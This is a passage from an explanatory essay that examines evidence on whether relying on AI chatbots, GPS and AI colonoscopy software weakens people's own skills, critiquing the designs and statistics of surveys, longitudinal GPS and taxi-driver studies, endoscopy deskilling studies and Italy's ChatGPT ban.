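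The claim that trust affects reflection entirely through use also looks doubtful. The paper estimates how strongly its measures are correlated, ignoring the sign and allowing for measurement error. The estimate for trust and reflection is about 0.84. If trust affected reflection only through use, it should be about 0.58, the product of the estimates for trust and use (0.725) and for use and reflection (0.806). The printed results also contain mistakes, as three of the seven 95% confidence intervals for trust and use do not contain their own estimates, two of them apparently because minus signs are missing.

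As in Gerlich's survey, the students' self-image could affect all their answers. Choudhuri and colleagues checked for this by testing whether a single factor explained most of the variation in the responses. It explained 27%, below their 50% threshold, so they concluded that bias was not a concern. But a shared bias could increase a correlation even if it were much too small to fail this check.

The paper's most surprising claim is that students who enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers are especially vulnerable. These students used AI more, and heavier use was linked to weaker self-reported thinking habits. The researchers multiplied the strengths of these two links and found, for example, that higher risk tolerance predicted 0.15 less reflection through greater AI use.

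That calculation doesn't show that AI affects these students more than others. Suppose an enthusiast uses AI for ten hours a week and a sceptic for two, and each hour lowers either student's reflection by one point. The enthusiast loses ten points and the sceptic two, though each hour affects them equally. To show that enthusiasts are more vulnerable, researchers would have to test whether the same increase in use goes with a larger drop in reflection among them. Choudhuri and colleagues made this kind of comparison for academic level and previous experience with AI, and found no significant differences. They don't report a comparison for enthusiasm, risk tolerance or confidence.

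### What would make a survey informative

The simplest improvement is to test people's reasoning. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about their AI habits and gave them seven questions with right answers, including the well-known bat-and-ball price puzzle, which tempts people into a quick mistake. Participants averaged 68%. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36.

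The survey had only 22 participants, so the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.07 and includes zero. With 300 participants, the same correlation would have an interval of about −0.45 to −0.26. Two of the 22 also didn't report working without AI, so a larger survey would need a supervised test. Even then, a scored test would only establish that a gap in unaided performance exists, not when it arose.

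Logging people's AI use and testing their reasoning would also prevent their self-image from influencing both measures through the way they answer survey questions. The logs would need to record what people asked for and how much of the output they kept, not just the number of sessions. They would need to cover personal accounts as well as those provided by an employer or university.

These surveys would benefit most from adding reasoning scores from before people began using AI, such as results from school or university entrance tests. The scores would show how much of the gap between people like Dana and Tom already existed. Researchers could then check whether people with the same earlier score now reason differently depending on how much they have relied on AI since.

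Controlling for one earlier test would not fully remove selection, because the test would measure ability imperfectly. With scores from two earlier tests, researchers could estimate the measurement error and correct for it. They would also need to know what else had changed since those tests, such as people's jobs and caseloads.

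## GPS users and taxi drivers followed over time

Gerlich had no scores from before people began using AI. Navigation researchers have done a little better by measuring the same people more than once. One team tested drivers twice, about three years apart, and another scanned the brains of trainee taxi drivers before and after they learned London's streets.

Suppose Dana and Tom had also taken their reasoning test two years ago, before either used a chatbot, and Dana scored 62 and Tom 70. Dana now scores 60 and Tom still scores 70. Eight points of the ten-point gap existed before the chatbot, and only two have appeared since. Comparing people with their own earlier scores, or baselines, removes any influence that adds or subtracts the same amount both times, even if nobody measured it, such as schooling or a gift for puzzles.

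Comparing a person's scores on two tests does not rule out influences that change between the tests. Dana's caseload could have doubled last spring, or poor health could have slowed her reasoning and led her to hand over more work. Even a fixed trait is a problem if it affects how fast people change, since a slow learner may gain less from two years at work and also rely on the chatbot more. Luck distorts the difference between the scores more than either score alone, because it affects both.

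### Thirteen drivers tested twice

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers helped the drivers estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers also rated how often they relied on GPS in various situations and how dependent on it they felt.

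The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without GPS. In both, paths led out like spokes from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. The larger maze had twelve paths, which the drivers saw in pairs, and one path in each pair led to an object. A driver could learn an object's position among the landmarks, which psychologists call a spatial memory strategy, or learn a turn, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. To find out which strategy each driver had used, the researchers paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned positions could still find the objects, but those who had learned turns often went wrong. Each driver took this test twice, making four choices each time.

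The smaller maze had eight paths. Drivers collected objects from four open paths and then had to find the rest in the other four. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and described how they had found their way.

About three years later the researchers invited everyone back, and only 13 returned. They had not planned a follow-up, and many participants had been students who had since moved away. The researchers asked how much these drivers had used GPS since the first test and compared that with the change in each maze score, controlling for the starting score and earlier GPS use. In the table below, a dagger marks the correlations the researchers counted as significant.

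| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First probe | −0.22† | 0.05 |
| Second probe | −0.08 | −0.68† |
| Both probes combined | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22† | −0.52† |
| Landmarks used | −0.21† | −0.32† |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26† | −0.57 |
| Use of a spatial memory strategy | −0.20† | −0.27 |

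Four other measures, two of learning speed and two of errors, had no clear link with GPS hours in either group.

GPS hours had almost no relationship with change on the first probe, or on the two probes combined, which weakens the suggestion from the −0.68 that heavy GPS use caused spatial memory to decline. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that the second probe also tests whether people learn from their mistakes on the first, so the two could differ for a real reason. In the full group of 50, however, the pattern was reversed, with GPS hours related to the first probe and not the second.

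Luck could also change these scores a lot. Each choice on a probe was between two paths, so a driver who guessed would average two out of four. If someone guessed both times, three years apart, their score would change by at least two points 29% of the time. A negative correlation between GPS use and change in score would also appear even if everyone improved, as long as heavy GPS users improved least.

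Of the 55 correlations the paper reports, including those for the two rating scales, 16 were significant, compared with about three expected by chance. But the 16 come from the same few people and from overlapping measures, so a couple of unusual drivers could have produced several of them. Repeatedly resampling the data for each correlation separately doesn't correct for testing so many relationships, although the researchers argue that their resampling method does.

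They also used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier to exclude zero in the direction they expected. With the usual two-tailed 95% interval, none of the five marked correlations for lifetime hours would clearly differ from zero. The interval for the largest, −0.26, would run from about −0.50 to 0.02. Among the 13 drivers who returned, the correlation of −0.68 would still clearly differ from zero, with an interval from about −0.91 to −0.14, but the correlations of −0.52 and −0.32 would not.

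### Could weaker navigators have turned to GPS?

Dahmani and Bohbot tested for reverse causation. They reasoned that if people used GPS to make up for poor navigation, heavy users should report a poor sense of direction. But the drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction, from a standard questionnaire, were almost unrelated to their lifetime GPS hours (correlation 0.07, interval −0.16 to 0.27). The researchers concluded that GPS use had probably harmed spatial memory, rather than the reverse.

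The test uses self-rated sense of direction as a proxy for the ability that might have led people to use GPS. It can only work if the ratings track that ability, and in this study they mostly didn't. The ratings had no significant relationship with any measure from the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated their sense of direction higher learned faster but did worse on the second probe, the same one that produced the −0.68 correlation. The correlation here was −0.28. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that nearly everyone did well in the smaller maze, and that confident people may have stuck rigidly to what they had learned in the larger one. Both explanations are reasonable, but the ratings are still a poor proxy for ability.

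This test could not have ruled out selection of the size assumed for AI earlier. Suppose GPS does no harm and weaker navigators use it more, so that ability and GPS hours correlate at −0.4, as in the AI example. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026) note in *Spatial Cognition in the Field* that, outside this study, people who rate their sense of direction highly navigate somewhat better. If the ratings correlated with ability at 0.3 and were linked to GPS hours only through ability, they would correlate with GPS hours at −0.12 (0.3 × −0.4). If weaker navigators instead tended to rate themselves higher, with a correlation of −0.28 between ratings and ability, the result would be 0.11. Both results are well inside the interval the researchers found.

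Drivers who felt more dependent on GPS did rate their sense of direction much lower, with a correlation of −0.58. This correlation is less informative because the dependence scale asked people whether they got lost easily without GPS, which is close to asking about their sense of direction again. The researchers adjusted for the sense-of-direction ratings when they analysed dependence, but those ratings are a poor proxy for navigational ability, so most of the bias from weaker navigators relying more on GPS remains.

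The check on the 13 returning drivers was weaker still. The researchers expected that, if worsening navigation had led people to use GPS, the heaviest users would report a decline in their sense of direction. The correlation between GPS hours and change in self-rating was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which excludes almost none of the possible values. When reporting this result, the researchers nevertheless state that any decline in spatial memory can be attributed to GPS, though in their discussion they warn against "any strong conclusions" from so few people.

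The maze scores would have made a better test. If weaker navigators turn to GPS, people who did badly in the mazes at the start should have used it more over the next three years, whatever they thought of their own abilities. Thirteen people would have been too few for this test too, but a larger study could settle the question.

In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) found that, among 895 drivers aged 65 and over, those who rated their own ability to find their way lower used GPS more often. How often they used it was not significantly related to their scores on tests of orientation and memory. As with reminders, confidence seems to affect who relies on the tool, separately from how well people perform.

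### Needing GPS and using it

People can feel that they need GPS without using it much, and feeling dependent on it and using it correlate differently with navigation ability. In the laboratory part of *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024), 61 participants followed set routes around a virtual campus and learned the positions of eight buildings. They then pointed towards buildings they couldn't see and placed all eight on a blank map. Those who reported depending more on GPS tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.34 (99% interval −0.60 to −0.01). The correlation was −0.23 for reported use of turn-by-turn directions, with an interval that included zero, and practically zero for reported use of GPS to plan routes or check traffic.

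Topete and colleagues give two explanations for findings like these. People who depend on GPS may lose their navigation skills through lack of practice, or people who navigate badly and anxiously may depend on GPS because they don't trust themselves. The two effects could also reinforce each other, as in the models of AI reliance described earlier. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

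They also found that people used GPS less in places they knew, regardless of how they rated their sense of direction. Hours of GPS use therefore partly measure how often someone goes somewhere unfamiliar. Morrissey and colleagues found that older drivers who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for those who didn't. GPS may encourage people to travel more, or people who travel a lot may have more reason to get it. Either way, heavy users would gain extra experience of new places, which could partly hide any harm from GPS.

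Relying on people's memory of their own GPS use is another weakness, which Stieger and colleagues avoided by having phones record Google Maps use. They followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks and also gave them a sense-of-direction questionnaire and a mental rotation test. Spatial orientation had no significant link with Google Maps use, whether recorded by phone or self-reported. Two weeks may be too short to represent years of habit, but the result makes it less likely that everyday users are the people who navigate worst.

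In a 2019 study by Ishikawa, which Topete and colleagues review, people who had accumulated more experience with in-car navigation found their way less efficiently and remembered the shape of their routes less accurately. These links remained after Ishikawa adjusted for self-rated sense of direction and for spatial skills such as mental rotation. The adjustment is better than none, but it relies on imperfect measures of ability. In earlier research that Stieger and colleagues list, mental rotation correlated with sense of direction at only 0.06 to 0.26, so adjusting for it does little to remove differences in people's navigation ability. The navigation test also had just three trials, which makes each person's score unreliable.

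*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of an environment, such as being able to draw a map of it, and at −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. Its correlation with performance on wayfinding tasks, such as reaching a destination, was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. The reviewers judged that more than two-thirds of the 23 studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

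The averages combine studies designed to answer different questions. Some researchers compared people who already differed in how much they used GPS, and others gave GPS to one group and withheld it from another. Heavier users did worse on knowledge of an environment in all five studies of the first kind. Among the six experiments, GPS users did worse in two and better in two, and the other two found no difference.

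Selection could produce that pattern, because it affects how much people choose to use GPS but not which group they are fairly assigned to in an experiment. However, the experiments are weaker evidence against harm than they appear from the count alone. In one of the two favourable experiments, people could use GPS during the test, and in the other they did better on only one feature of the maps they drew. Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, which would be too short for a general ability to decline. Miola and colleagues describe the relationship as running in both directions, where poor navigators use GPS more and this weakens their abilities further. That is plausible, but only two of the 23 studies followed anyone over time, and one of those was the study of 13 drivers.

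### People told to use GPS

Heft, Schwimmer and Edmunds (2021), in *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, dealt with selection by randomly assigning 21 students to two groups. Everyone wore a headset and drove a simulated car through a large virtual city. Ten followed a line on a GPS screen in the car. The other eleven had no screen, and an experimenter told them to go left or right just before each turn. After a ten-minute break, everyone drove the same route again without help.

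Students who had used GPS chose correctly at 71% of junctions, compared with 84% for the others. The routes had 18 or 19 junctions, so the GPS group made between two and three more mistakes on average. This difference is very large by the usual standards (Cohen's *d* = 1.81), but with so few students, the true value could plausibly range from about 0.8 to 2.8.

The GPS group had never known the route, so the experiment is good evidence of missed learning. It does not show that their general ability to navigate declined. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask both groups to find their way around an unfamiliar city without help. The other students were also following instructions, so the experiment did not compare GPS with independent navigation. Heft and colleagues think the screen drew people's eyes away from the road, and a GPS device that gave only spoken directions might have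 done less harm.

A study of lasting decline would need to assign people to use GPS for months and test their navigation before and after. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came close to this design in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. They asked 17 people to navigate with GPS in smart glasses for at least three hours a week over three months. Another 16 explored new places on foot without GPS. Before and after the three months, both groups learned their way around a virtual city and then had to find places in it without a map.

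Without the map, the GPS group did not change significantly relative to the comparison group in how directly people travelled or how accurately they pointed to where they had started. With the map, the GPS group became better at pointing. The researchers also scanned people's brains and found that activity in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, became slightly less synchronised with some other regions in the GPS group and slightly more synchronised in the comparison group. They called this analysis exploratory because they had tested more than 120 connections without fully correcting for false positives.

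The lack of a decline is mildly reassuring, but with 17 people in one group and 16 in the other, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The glasses recorded an average of 33 hours of GPS use per person, far less than many drivers build up in a year. There was also some selection, because the researchers formed the groups according to people's readiness to wear the device. People who already wore glasses, for example, went into the comparison group. The tests beforehand helped correct for differences in starting ability, but not for differences in how quickly the two groups would have improved anyway.

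### Taxi drivers before and after they learned London

London's taxi drivers must qualify without GPS. They spend three or four years memorising about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, known as "the Knowledge", and then have to pass a demanding series of exams. For researchers, they are the opposite of heavy GPS users because they practise navigation far more than almost anyone else.

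In 2000 Maguire and colleagues compared the brains of working taxi drivers with those of other people. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* recounts that the drivers had a larger posterior (rear) hippocampus, and that the difference was greater in those who had driven a taxi for longer. Practice could explain both findings, but so could differences that existed before the drivers started the job. People born with a large posterior hippocampus might be more likely to become taxi drivers, and those who found the job easy might stay in it longer.

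Researchers later compared taxi drivers with London bus drivers, who spend as long at the wheel but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers still had a larger posterior hippocampus, according to *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?*, so driving alone could not explain the difference. Selection could still explain it, because only taxi drivers have to pass the Knowledge.

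Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned and tested 79 men who were just beginning to train as London taxi drivers and 31 men who were not training. They repeated the scans and tests three to four years later. By then 41 of the trainees had qualified, and 39 of them returned. Another 20, who had given up or failed, also returned. The remaining 18, who had stopped training or never attempted an exam, did not.

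At the start, the three groups did not differ significantly in age, education, intelligence, memory or brain structure. The trainees who later qualified did not start with a larger posterior hippocampus, although the selection explanation for the 2000 result predicts that they would. Three to four years later, their posterior hippocampus had grown. The researchers found no significant change in the trainees who had failed or in the men who had not trained.

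Qualifying also seemed to make drivers worse at some memory tasks. The newly qualified drivers were better than the untrained men at judging which London landmarks were close together, but worse at redrawing a complicated figure half an hour after seeing it. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* describes a similar trade-off in working drivers, who knew London better than other people but remembered fewer word pairs. That study compared the groups only once, so its drivers might always have been worse at such tasks, but the trainees had shown no such weakness before they began training.

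The design is a good model for research on reliance because it combines a baseline, several years of real activity and a comparison group that started the same training. But the researchers tested for brain growth in each group separately, and finding a significant change in 39 people but not in 20 doesn't by itself show that the two groups changed by different amounts. Growth was also harder to detect in the smaller group. Brain scans are also a poor substitute for testing what people can do. Even the trainees who failed were better than the untrained men at judging distances between landmarks, so they had evidently learned a good deal about London without any detectable change in their brains.

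The study also concerns the gains from practice rather than the losses from giving it up. Woollett and Maguire mention earlier research on retired taxi drivers, whose brains and memory showed the opposite pattern to those of working drivers, so the gains may fade once people stop navigating for a living. But those researchers did not follow the same drivers from work into retirement, and the retired drivers may have differed from the others all along.

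Some selection remains even in the trainee study, because nobody assigned the men to qualify or fail. Those who qualified trained for about 35 hours a week on average and those who failed for about 17, or roughly 5,800 hours against 2,600 over the whole course. The extra practice may explain why only the brains of those who qualified changed, but it doesn't explain why those men practised more. Trainees who gave up mostly blamed money, family and lack of time, though Woollett and Maguire suspect that some of them were really struggling with the memorising. The men who qualified may also have had brains that respond more readily to training, which a scan taken before training might not reveal. Researchers would have had to assign the training hours at random to separate the effect of practice from the traits of people who keep practising.

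## Professionals before and after AI arrives, and during outages

An employer who installs an AI system usually gives it to everyone, including staff who would never have chosen it. Researchers can then compare the same people's work before and after the system arrived. Workers' confidence, ability and interest in technology did not determine when they got the system, so the comparison avoids much of the selection bias in the surveys and the GPS studies.

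As with the drivers tested twice, something else may have changed in the meantime, such as the staff's workload, clients or experience. Researchers also need to find work that people still do without AI after it arrives, and that work may not be typical.

In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients are older and half are younger. Doctors find growths in 40% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones, or 30% overall. The clinic then installs AI, and the doctors use it for most of the older patients. Three-quarters of the patients they examine without AI are now younger, so they find growths in only 25% of them. The unaided detection rate has fallen by five percentage points even though the doctors are as skilled as before.

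### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

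The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, in which the software turned on automatically for everyone examined on certain dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues studied patients who came for diagnosis, not screening, but the day's setting applied to them too. Doctors therefore couldn't save the AI for particular patients, as they did in the hypothetical clinic. However, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been assigned to that group at random. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to be examined before or after the software arrived.

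| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| About three months after, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| About three months after, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). If doctors did start missing growths, the ones they missed were probably mostly less dangerous.

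### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the freed capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time.

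The figures leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the rise doesn't show that their workload nearly doubled. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies before AI. Such similar counts would be very unlikely if the researchers had included every eligible examination over three months. If they instead took about 200 from each centre, part of the rise would come from how they collected the data.

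A different mix of patients is at least as plausible an explanation. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The patients were slightly younger after AI arrived (median age 59, down from 62), but age explains little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas or cancers in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points for age alone to lower the overall rate by six points. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the examination left the result almost unchanged. But the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the adjustment could have missed an important difference.

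They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which Zhou notes could have affected detection considerably. That record would have helped distinguish hurried doctors from less observant ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause, since the comparison runs from autumn into winter.

The results from days with AI also suggest that something besides lost skill lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20%. If neither the patients nor the doctors' skill had changed, doctors who used to find adenomas in 28.4% of patients should have found them in about 34% with AI. They found them in 25.3%, a larger shortfall than on days without AI. A loss of unaided skill should mainly lower detection on days without AI, when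 no software marks what the doctor has overlooked, whereas different patients or a rushed schedule would lower both rates.

This argument isn't conclusive, because doctors may have begun to search less carefully whether or not the AI was on. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less when AI helped them look for polyps. The software may also help less in everyday practice than in trials. The difference between the rate before AI and the later rate with AI on could also be due to chance.

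Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. If working with AI lowers unaided detection, trials in which the same doctors work with and without it will exaggerate its benefits. Someone who saw only the later period would credit AI with raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although both figures are below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before it arrived.

### Which doctors changed

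Detection rates fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, from 34.6% to 24.6% combined, compared with a fall from 22.3% to 19.7% at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason. An unusually high rate in one period is often partly due to chance, so it tends to drop in the next period even if nothing has changed. This could explain why the two highest centres fell most, but it can explain the overall fall only if the four centres' combined rate was also high by chance in the autumn.

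The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's drop could easily be due to chance. Much of the overall result therefore comes from five doctors, whose patients or working conditions may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argued in a letter to the journal that doctors with reliable help spotting polyps may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole intestinal wall. They don't consider this harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them.

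Changed habits and lost skill can produce the same detection rate on an ordinary working day. A reminder to be thorough might restore the old detection rate of a doctor who has stopped searching systematically, but it would not do so for one who has lost the skill. The Polish study didn't test this. Its doctors also kept using AI on other days throughout the study, so it can't show whether their unaided detection would have recovered if they had stopped.

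In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compared their result with the decline of manual skill among pilots, but wrote that their study "was designed to generate hypotheses" and that trials must establish whether the effect is real. Budzyń and Romańczyk had earlier been less cautious, telling GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". Lenharo went further and presented the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities, but also reported Mori's view that the finding needs confirmation.

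### Adding a comparison group

Clinics that had no AI that winter would have made the Polish result much easier to interpret. Researchers could have used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that received AI:

effect = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

If similar Polish clinics without AI had also taken more patients from their waiting lists, and their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 24%, four of the six points would reflect a nationwide change and only two could be due to AI. If the rate at those clinics had stayed at 28%, all six points could be due to AI.

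Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, had such a comparison group. The US Veterans Health Administration equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with AI devices, and another 97 served as controls. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The calculation is:

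(54.9 − 50.7) − (51.1 − 51.8) = 4.2 + 0.7 = 4.9 points

Looking only at the facilities with devices would give 4.2 points. Comparing the two groups only after the devices arrived would give 3.8, because the facilities that received them started slightly behind.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which researchers call parallel trends. They can't check this directly, but they can see whether the groups were changing at similar rates before AI arrived. The assumption is more plausible in the Veterans study because the hospitals that got the devices were chosen at random. If the best-run hospitals had volunteered instead, they might have been improving faster than the others even without the devices.

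The 4.9-point difference measures the effect of access to the devices, because it compares facilities that had them with facilities that didn't, regardless of how much each doctor used them. It can't show what happened to unaided detection. According to Calafiore, an accompanying editorial warned that the devices might hide trainees' lack of skill until someone took the devices away.

### Half the rooms in Japan

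Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, did measure work without AI, over a much longer period than the Polish team. One Japanese centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room from 2021 to 2023. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room who had similar recorded characteristics, giving 2,356 in each group.

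Okumura and colleagues tracked the doctors with a running total that rises when a doctor finds adenomas more often than expected and falls when the doctor finds them less often. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change there. The researchers concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

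Over three years, doctors could improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, the study could not rule this out. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, found the results reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also described the fall in the Polish study as especially marked among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.

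Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggested a more worrying reading of the Japanese data, that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. Doctors working without AI had found more of the serious growths, and had detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those using it.

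*Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's team, reports invasive cancers at 1.8% in the group without AI and 0.7% in the group with it, and adenomas with severely abnormal cells at 4.6% and 3.0%. These percentages don't match the counts if they are shares of patients, since the group without AI had 31 cancers, which is 1.3% of 2,356 patients. They are probably shares of all the growths found. AI helps doctors find many small growths, which makes the serious ones a smaller share of the total even if doctors find just as many serious ones.

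The counts are less alarming. Doctors found nearly as many severely abnormal adenomas with AI (72) as without it (79). The difference in cancers, 16 with AI against 31 without, is harder to dismiss, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

In its reply, the team blames confounders that the matching missed. It argues that doctors should have seen the cancers with or without AI, since they averaged about two centimetres across, so the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed from the start. This explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens the reassuring result. If patients with more disease tended to end up in the rooms without AI, they could have kept the detection rate there high while the doctors' unaided skill declined. The team also writes that existing studies of deskilling differ too much to allow definite conclusions.

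### Taking AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after AI is taken away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

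| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the third in either group. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting decline as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Chance could also explain the difference between the Polish and Norwegian estimates.

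Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for that difference. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Working with AI may make doctors less attentive, and this effect may fade after they stop using it. If so, the Polish study found a temporary change in behaviour, not a loss of skill.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on AI too little to show what happens to people who depend on it. They found no more polyps with AI than without it, and the researchers suspect that some of them disliked the software and used it poorly. The study also counted only polyps of at least five millimetres, which could have hidden a decline in skill. AI mainly helps with smaller polyps, and doctors who had grown used to its help might miss those first.

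Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from changes over time. The less experienced group reached the third phase an average of 17 months after the first, and during that time they could have improved enough to cancel out some harm from AI. The trial would have been more informative if some doctors had worked without AI throughout. Three of the less experienced doctors also did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

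Beginners who use AI risk failing to learn skills, rather than losing skills they already have. However, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study had only six endoscopists, so a difference in talent between two or three of them could have produced the result.

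### What a drop during an outage means

When a server fails or a government blocks a website, everyone who used the tool it provided has to manage without it. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment when it affects people for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

Performance can drop during an outage simply because people lose the tool's help, even if their skills are intact. Suppose Dana wrote four reports a week before she had a chatbot and six a week with it. If the chatbot goes down and she writes four, her output has fallen by a third, but her unaided performance hasn't changed.

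If she writes only three reports, she is doing worse than before she had the chatbot, but disruption could still be the reason. She may have planned her week around the chatbot, left her notes in it or put off the harder reports until it comes back. Lost skill would be a better explanation if she still wrote only three after reorganising her work, and better still if colleagues who had never used the chatbot kept up their output.

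### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and its maker, OpenAI, blocked users there for four weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal who shared their work on GitHub, a website for software projects. They compared changes in Italy with changes in the other two countries over 16 weeks, starting eight weeks before the ban. They also adjusted for each person's usual level of activity and for events that affected all three countries in the same week.

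During the ban, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% relative to that of programmers in the other two countries. Output means the number of projects they started, changes they made to code and changes they proposed to other people's projects. Bonabi and colleagues report that activity in the three countries had followed parallel trends before the ban. They also checked whether people had got round the ban with other chatbots or software that hides a user's location, and concluded that this had not affected the results much.

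The 6.4% drop is again an effect of access, averaged over all the programmers in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it and the ban didn't affect the rest, users' output would have fallen by about 19%.

None of this shows that programmers lost skill. The study compares work with ChatGPT to work without it, and doesn't measure what each programmer could do before ChatGPT existed. The chatbot had also been public for only four months when the ban began, so established skills had little time to fade.

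The study measures "skill acquisition" by counting the programming languages that people used for the first time, and this number fell by 8.4% during the ban. But someone can ask ChatGPT for a program in an unfamiliar language and publish it without learning the language. The fall therefore doesn't establish how much people had been learning with ChatGPT, only that they tried fewer new languages without it.

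A third result is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. After the ban ended, Italian programmers reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more, which Bonabi and colleagues credit to the return of access. But their model measures this increase against the weeks before the ban, when Italians could also use ChatGPT. People may have been catching up on postponed work, or the publicity may have brought in new users.

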